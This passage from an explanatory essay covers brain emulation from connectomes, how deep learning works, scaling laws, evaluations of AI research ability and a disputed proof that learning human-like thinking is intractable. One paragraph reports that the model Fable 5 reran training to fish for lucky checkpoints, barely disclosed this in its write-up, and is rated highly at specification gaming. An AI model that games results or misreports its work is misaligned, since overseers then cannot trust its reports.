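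Mapping the wiring requires a dead brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each neuron.

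Next, researchers choose a mathematical model of a neuron and set its parameters. Recordings of neural activity help, but very few come from an animal whose wiring has also been mapped. Researchers fill the gaps with measurements from other neurons or other species, or adjust the parameters until the model behaves as it should. Then they connect the model to a simulated body, so that the body's movements change the model's sensory input, and compare its behavior with the real animal's. The comparison is a fair test only if it includes results they did not use to set the parameters, such as the effect of silencing a particular neuron.

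### One neuron up to its first spike

Many whole-brain models use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which ignores a neuron's shape and most of its chemistry. It has a single voltage, *V*, that changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I$$

Here *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage of a neuron that receives no input, and *I* is the combined input from other neurons, expressed in millivolts (mV). The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest more strongly the further it has moved. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage returns to rest.

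Suppose the resting voltage is −60 mV, the threshold is −50 mV, τ is 20 milliseconds (ms), and other neurons supply a steady push of 15 mV. The neuron fires if its voltage rises by 10 mV. A computer calculates the voltage in short steps. If each step lasts 5 ms, a quarter of τ, the voltage rises at each step by a quarter of the gap between 15 mV and its current height above rest.

| Time (ms) | Height above rest (mV) | Rise over the next 5 ms (mV) |
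|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 6.56 | 2.11 |
| 15 | 8.67 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 10.25 | Spike |

The exact solution is 20 × ln 3, or about 22 ms, and shorter steps would bring the computer's answer closer to it. If the push stays the same, the neuron will keep firing about 45 times a second. With a push of 9 mV it would never fire, because the leak would stop the voltage from rising past 9 mV above rest.

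### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. In 1986, a team published a map of its wiring, pieced together from several animals. The work took 15 years and included tracing neurons through printed images with coloured pens. Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a model worm that can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the model worm cannot respond to what it touches. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals travel both ways. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, fewer than half of the worm's total, along with 96 muscles. It reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical much as a real worm does.

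The worm's wiring map does not reliably predict how signals travel. In one experiment, researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed include none of them. The wiring also varies, and as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Both worms still behave normally, so many of these details may not matter, but nobody knows which ones.

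Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. By the group's own trend, predicting roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation, because nothing in it corresponds to the worm's own circuits.

### The fly model with one adjustable number

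Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with a much larger brain. They used a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and made every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. When one neuron spikes, the size of its push on another is

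*w* × (the number of synapses from the first to the second) × (+1 or −1)

The sign depends on which chemical the first neuron probably releases, since some chemicals excite other neurons and some inhibit them. The strength *w* is the same throughout the brain, and it was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

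The team then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The model also led to the discovery that a certain group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. Philip Shiu is an author of both works, so this assessment is not independent. But with only one adjustable number, the team had very little room to tune the model to match the experiments, so the wiring itself must account for much of the success.

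The predictions mainly concerned feeding and antenna grooming, which researchers had already studied closely. In both, a taste or a touch leads fairly directly to a movement. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and it leaves out direct electrical links between neurons. It also treats dopamine as a simple "on" signal, although in a real fly dopamine can change how whole circuits respond. The model provides little evidence about whether the same method would capture learning, or a choice between two foods.

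### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then eats. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fly. The foundation supports brain emulation research but rejected the claim.

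The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the body touches virtual food or dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 ms. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, such as two that control turning and one that controls forward speed. These readings direct controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The body moves for 15 ms, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon compares this approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

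Eon acknowledges several limits to its demonstration and does not regard it as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. It also added a model of the visual system, but that model's activity is so far somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

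The Carboncopies Foundation objects that a body with ready-made skills can hide a bad brain model. If the body's controllers already handle balance and stepping, even a random signal may produce what looks like a walk. The foundation wants to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, rather than by whether the virtual fly reaches the food. Shiu, also Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly". The brain model helps determine when the virtual fly turns, grooms or eats, but it does not compute the leg movements.

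### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton et al., 2026) showed how little a realistic walk proves. The team, at the University of Washington, put a worm's nervous system in control of a fly's body.

They modelled all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, basing the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in the real worm. The virtual fly had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its legs and body. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. They put an artificial neural network, called a decoder, between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors in the fly's legs.

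The team trained only the decoder and left the worm's connections unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to choose those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

The resulting creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between its six legs. Yet worms have no legs and move by wiggling, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the whole worm. The leg sensors drove the worm network, so it produced varied signals that rose and fell with each step. The decoder learned to turn those signals into the correct leg movements. A neuroscientist watching the worm's neurons would have seen regular rhythms in time with the walk, but would have learned nothing from them about how a fly or a worm moves.

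Brunton and colleagues believe that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that the team had not tested this. One reviewer also doubted that the model was entirely meaningless, since worms crawl rhythmically and the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The reviewer asked how anyone who did not already know that the model contained the wrong brain could have discovered the problem from the trained model alone.

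Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests a partial answer in The Transmitter, which is to scramble the connections and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the wiring was not responsible for it. The sphinx does not show that Eon's fly would fail this test, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand and had not published enough detail for anyone to rebuild its system. The sphinx is even less of a problem for the 2024 fly model, which had no trained decoder and which researchers tested by comparing particular neurons with their counterparts in real flies.

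### The male fly map of September 2026

Part of the difficulty was that the earlier map stopped at the fly's neck. On September 3, 2026, an international team published the wiring of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) counts 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The work took 44 person-years of labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the result the largest brain map to date.

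Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, so they need a trained decoder to fill in less of the path. The map also shows that small differences in wiring can matter. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are absent from the female brain or differ from their female counterparts, yet males and females respond very differently to some of the same sights and smells. A copy that got 95% of the neurons right could therefore behave like a fly of the other sex.

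Within days of the virtual fly's release, people posted videos on social media of it playing computer games, including one in which players slice blocks in time to music. Mineault looked at the projects whose code he could find. The author of the music game video said that the fly had trained too heavily on one song and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, so the connectome didn't matter. Mineault concluded that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement was still a research problem.

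### The distance to a human brain

The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, in 2025 dollars. The table shows how far the work had got in each animal, based mostly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
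| Worm | 300 | All, several times | About half of the neurons | Zigzagging towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing not yet fully checked | About 80% of the brain | Control of the eyes, swimming in response to moving scenes |
| Adult fruit fly | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain, but too blurred to separate all the neurons | Feeding, grooming |
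| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Very large networks without real wiring |

The human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly. At the fly project's pace, mapping a human brain would take more than 20 million years of human labour, and at $100 per neuron it would cost $8.6 trillion. Storing the images would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Human neurons are also larger and more complicated than those of a fish larva. But newer software makes at most a tenth as many of the key errors, so labour and cost should continue to fall.

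Mapping a brain's wiring is probably easier than recording its activity. A preserved brain does not change, so a laboratory can spend decades scanning it. Activity has to be recorded in a living brain, where light penetrates only so far and electrodes damage tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its appearance and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

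The Human Brain Project set out to simulate the human brain before there was enough data to do so. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who proposed it, said in 2009 that a working model was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union made the project one of its largest research programmes. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested the following year, partly because they thought a simulation of the whole brain was premature. The project turned increasingly to brain atlases and computing tools, and it ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human mind. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* mentions Markram's earlier Blue Brain Project as a warning that adding biological detail to a model may not produce deeper insight.

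### How much theory the copy still needs

The builders of a brain emulation have to decide which of the brain's details to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves wrote, "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Builders need theories of the parts to know which data to collect, and some knowledge of what the whole brain does to tell whether the copy works.

Their plan depends on what they call scale separation, a dividing line below which the details can be ignored. The currents in a computer chip vary all the time, but the computer's logic depends only on whether each one stands for a 0 or a 1, so an emulator can track the zeros and ones and ignore the currents. A turbulent fluid has no such line. Small swirls continually affect large ones, so a forecaster would have to model all of them. If brains have no dividing line at any manageable level, emulation will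 not work.

Brains can be sensitive to small events, since stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it has sensed. This suggests that a copy of a brain has to reproduce individual neurons, but doesn't show whether it also has to reproduce individual molecules.

Experiments might settle this without a theory of thought. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting all the data they can on worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to find out which details a model needs in order to behave like the animal. If a worm model without neuropeptides crawls and learns as well as one with them, the modellers can leave them out. Recordings of neural activity will often not be enough, because many different model settings can produce the same activity. Researchers will also have to stimulate and silence neurons and check whether the model reacts as the animal does.

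The answers may not apply to people. Many worm neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes. Mineault adds that the wiring of a fly's brain varies little from fly to fly and determines much of the fly's behavior, while a mammal's cortex depends more on learning. A person's ability to speak French or prove theorems presumably depends on the strengths of trillions of synapses. To copy that ability, researchers would have to read those strengths from dead tissue. The copy would also need the rules by which synapses change, or it could not learn anything new.

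The New Atlantis essay was therefore partly right that emulation requires knowing how the brain implements the mind's program. Builders have to know which physical features of the brain matter, but not what the program is. They need a theory of neurons and synapses, which is much less than a theory of intelligence and which laboratories can test on small pieces of tissue. Nobody has such a theory in enough detail yet. If some abilities have no description simpler than the interactions that produce them, as Marr suspected, a theory of the parts may be the only kind available for them.

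### What a successful copy would explain

A working copy of a human brain would show that following local rules for neurons and synapses is enough to produce a person's intellectual abilities. The program as a whole would speak French even though no part of it understood the language. This would be about the strongest possible evidence that intelligence, as judged by behaviour, is mechanical. Critics could still deny that the copy was conscious.

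The copy would not explain how the mechanism works. Its makers would have reproduced the brain only at Marr's bottom level. They could examine and change any part of the copy, but interpretability researchers can already do this with language models and are still looking for an explanation of how the models work. The makers could run the copy faster or make more copies, but they would not know how to design a better one.

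A failed copy would be much harder to interpret. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that attempting emulation would test the assumptions behind it, including the one that a computer can reproduce everything in the brain that affects behaviour. Suppose a careful emulation of a mouse never learns its way around a maze. A defender of the mystical view might say that it lacks something no machine could have, while a neuroscientist would probably suspect a missing chemical or a wrong rule for how synapses change. The neuroscientist could make those repairs and try again. The defender would need to predict which abilities would still be missing after every repair.

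## Training a system without a theory of what it learns

Engineers built today's AI by writing short learning procedures and running them on huge amounts of data, without explaining how people think or copying anyone's brain. This third route is about as old as the other two. Alan Turing set it out in the 1950 paper that also described his unpredictable Manchester program.

### The child machine and the Bitter Lesson

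Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage, even if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. A teacher would use rewards and punishments to make some of the machine's actions more likely and others less so. Turing taught a machine of his own a few things this way, though he thought his teaching too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also expected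 the teacher to "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, but still able to predict some of its behaviour.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that seventy years of AI research supported a similar approach. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress stalled. Meanwhile, computing became much cheaper, and simpler methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded what linguists knew about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that keep improving with more computing. He considered the contents of a mind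 hopelessly complex, so he advised researchers to build in those two methods and let the system discover the contents itself.

Deep Blue and the image networks that Sutton praised also relied on some human knowledge. Deep Blue's makers took plenty of advice from grandmasters on how to judge a position. The image networks apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. But that is a single assumption, compared with Cyc's 30 million hand-written rules.

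### The recipe

Most current AI comes from deep learning, which means training neural networks that have many layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients:

- The architecture is the arrangement of simple operations that turns an input into an output. It contains adjustable numbers, the weights.
- The data are the examples.
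- The objective is a formula that scores the network on the data. The score is called the loss, and lower is better.
- The learning rule changes the weights to reduce the loss, starting from random values.

The basic learning rule is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, *t* counts the steps and *L* is the loss. The gradient, ∇*L*, measures how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step, and the minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

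Suppose a language model has a single weight, θ, and predicts only whether "thunder and" continues with "lightning" or "rain". It gives "lightning" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>) and "rain" the rest. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The weight starts at 0, which makes both words 50% likely. If the next word in the training text is "lightning", the slope of the loss is −(1 − *p*), or −0.5, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight becomes 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The table shows the effect of training on the same phrase again.

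| Times seen | θ | Probability of "lightning" | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.35 | −0.29 |

When a text says "thunder and rain", the step moves the weight the other way. If nine texts in ten say "lightning", the weight ends up hovering around 2.2 without anyone having set it to that value. At 2.2, the probability of "lightning" is 90%.

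A real language model has billions of weights and tens of thousands of possible next words or word pieces, but the step is the same. Grammar, facts about the world and some kinds of reasoning help predict text, so weights that capture them reduce the loss. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which resembles the rewards and punishments Turing proposed.

### A short recipe and a long result

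Lillicrap and Kording divide a trained system into principles and data because a hundred lines of training code can produce millions of weights. The papers behind AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, make the same division. They give the architecture, loss and learning rule in short equations that a student can follow, and refer to the data for everything else. A reader can rebuild the system from this description and predict what some changes would do. But nobody could explain the rest to a colleague, because it depends on too much data, such as a million images.

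Researchers have tried to shrink trained networks, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, networks that sort everyday photographs do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions are no easier for a person to understand. They also cite estimates that a person can recognise around 30,000 kinds of object and stores more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

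The recipe alone is therefore not a short description of the finished network, because reproducing the same weights also requires the same data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is an exception. In 2017, it learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules are short, and a short random-number generator can supply the starting weights and the random choices during play. A short program can therefore produce the whole trained network, despite its millions of weights. Yet the only known way to get from that program to the network is to run the training, much as a genome has to go through development to produce a brain.

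Lillicrap and Kording think this means neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns before they ask how it works. If they are right, learning may be the part of intelligence that has a compact theory.

### One scaling law

Turing expected the teacher to be able to predict some of what the pupil would do, and in one respect engineers can do this very accurately. A network's loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data or the computing spent on it grows. These curves are called scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the best-known ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For a language model with *N* weights and plenty of data, they found that the loss was roughly

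$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The loss is the −ln(probability) from the thunder example, averaged over many words, so it can be converted back into a typical probability for the word or piece of a word that actually came next.

| Weights | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 1 in 55 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 1 in 29 |
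| 100 million | 2.83 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of weights cuts the loss by about 16%. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many weights. Later researchers tuned the training better and revised the numbers, but curves of this general kind still fit.

A company can use such a curve to forecast the loss of a costly model from a few cheap ones. The curve does not show what the model will learn, or whether it will be able to do algebra. The power law is an observed regularity, and Simon and colleagues add that nobody knows why the loss follows it or what sets the exponent.

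### What trained systems can do by late 2026

The nonprofit METR tests AI models on a range of tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it. Its original results showed that the length of task the best models could complete doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Coding and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody can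 quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model further training. Each person worked with one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random: the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Fable 5 has also done well at a similar task on its own. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a network as fast as possible, on a single graphics processor, to classify 94% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. The post rates Fable 5 as the state of the art at this contest and at "specification gaming", or exploiting loopholes in a task's rules.

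Inventing a method is harder than speeding one up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

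On a generous reading, Sol got 35% of the human technique's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method scores anywhere from 48 to 52 by luck, ten runs will probably include one near 52, and reporting only that run would show a gain that isn't there. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the technique in their training data did better, but still did not fully match it.

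The company Prime Intellect saw something similar in its own tests, where the winning methods all resembled ones that people had already published. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe progress as exceptionally fast, and the companies are getting a lot of help from models that cannot do the whole job. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

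These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build any. The systems do a large and growing part of a skilled person's intellectual work, but not yet all of it. Invention and judgment lag behind coding, and nobody has a theory that explains why. A good guess is that the answers are harder to check.

### Whether a theory is arriving afterwards

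Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824. Simon and colleagues think deep learning is in a similar period between invention and theory. Steam engines led to thermodynamics, which explains far more than engines, and aeroplanes built largely by trial and error led to an aerodynamics that also explains how birds fly. Simon and colleagues expect a "mechanics" of learning that describes how weights change during training, much as physics describes how objects move under forces. Researchers can observe the whole process, because they write the learning rule and can record every weight at every step.

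They offer five lines of evidence.

**Under certain conditions, mathematicians can calculate the whole course of training for some simplified networks.** Each layer of these networks only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the network's output is a linear function of its input, but the way it learns is still complicated. It learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

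**Very large networks can be simpler to analyse than small ones**, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule. Theorists who study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer have found two ways in which they can learn. In "lazy" learning, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In "rich" learning, the neurons change to represent patterns in the data. The factor used to scale the network's output can determine which kind of learning occurs. In one experiment with 200 neurons, a scale of 0.1 produced rich learning and a scale of 30 produced lazy learning.

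**A few overall measurements of training follow simple laws.** Scaling laws are the main example. Another law concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *h*, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further away. Steps approach the bottom only when the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks using all the data at each step, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there.

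**Theorists can explain some of the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error.** The best learning rate normally changes with the size of the network. Theorists found a way to scale the settings that keeps the best learning rate almost the same, so engineers can tune a small, cheap model and use the result in a large one.

**Different networks often end up alike.** Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although the degree of similarity depends on the measure. Behaviour that many systems share may have an explanation that does not depend on any one system's details.

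Simon and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the theory of deep learning. Engineers still find most of their training methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work. Nobody has a general solution for networks that are realistic in both how they learn and what they compute. Nobody knows why some learning rules work better than others on language models, and interpretability researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of the "features" they look for. Deep learning's success depends on the structure in natural data, but there is no theory of that structure. No learner does better than any other on average over all possible data, so deep learning must be exploiting something that real images and texts have in common.

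They may well get their theory, and transferring settings from small models to large ones already works in practice. But their argument is about the process of learning, and they say explicitly that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They leave the study of what a network has learned to interpretability and to a kind of psychology of models. Even a complete theory would tell an engineer how to train a system, not how to write it directly. In the terms of the theory route, it would explain learners well enough to build them, but what they learn would still come from the data.

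### A claimed proof that training cannot work

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no practical method can learn human-like thinking from data. They do not appeal to anything beyond mechanism, and they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. Their claim is about how long the learning would take.

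They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source, *D*, that pairs situations with human behaviour, and the examples contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

$$\Pr\left[A(s)\ \text{is human-like}\right] \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

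The situation *s* comes from the source and takes up to *n* bits to describe. The baseline *c* is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, which is the number of behaviours a person might show in that situation divided by the number of possible behaviours. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if situations take 100 bits and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, being right 51% of the time could be enough. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

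A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. For *n* = 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> is a million steps, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable, given standard assumptions. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must decide which. Either some efficient program of at most a given length always predicts the 0 or 1 from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

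The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method exists that solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle as though they were situations and human behaviour, and let it produce a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, nothing it finds can do so.
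5. The best score therefore solves the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So the fast method does not exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but wrong in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building one ability at a time, because anyone who could quickly build the parts and join them together would have solved the whole problem quickly.

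### What the proof assumes about the data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the mistake is in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including a cipher. A method that learns to hold a conversation need not be able to break codes, so its failure on the puzzle would not be a contradiction.

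In the appendix to their paper, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work for examples from any source. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work under this requirement. But it then proves only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, and computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s. Shane Legg's theorem about prediction has the same limitation, since people can't learn every pattern either.

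Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs" and prove that no practical method can learn to label photographs, even though AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. One could even "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

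A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. It would also have to account for the way some learning methods suit particular kinds of data, as networks with repeated detectors suit images. Showing that a machine can't learn some part of human behaviour would not separate machines from people if other people couldn't learn it either. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no amount of data would let a machine or another person predict the result. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and the question remains open.

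I find that reply convincing as a criticism of the proof.

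## The mystical view and the replies to it

Van Rooij and colleagues accepted that thinking is computation and claimed only that no practical method could learn it. The mystical view goes further and holds that no mechanism could have human intelligence, even with unlimited time and data.

### The argument and its premises

Defenders of the view seldom set it out step by step. A strong version would run as follows, where X is whatever mechanisms lack:

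1. Human intelligence depends on X.
2. No mechanism has X, whatever its parts and their arrangement.
3. Nothing without X can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.
4. Whatever people can fully explain or build is a mechanism.
5. So people can neither fully explain human intelligence nor build a machine that matches it.

The first half of the conclusion, that nobody can fully explain human intelligence, follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. The second half, that nobody can build a match for it, also needs premise 3. Without premise 3, a machine might do the same work by other means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Many defenders argue at length for premise 2 but hardly at all for premise 3.

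People who hold the mystical view disagree about what intelligence involves beyond mechanism. Some say that an immaterial soul does the thinking. Others say that reason is a power that no arrangement of parts could have, whether or not there is a separate soul. A few say only that intelligence is real and that nothing more basic explains it.

### Descartes and the soul

René Descartes thought animals were machines. In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), he wrote that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but that two tests would always expose a mechanical person.

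One was language. University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* translates his claim that machines could never use words, "composing them as we do in order to declare our thoughts to others". He allowed that a machine might produce some words, such as asking what someone wanted when they touched it in one place, or cry out when they touched it in another. But he thought it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

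Descartes's other test was all-round competence. He thought a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others. He called reason a universal instrument, useful in every situation, whereas a machine needed a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

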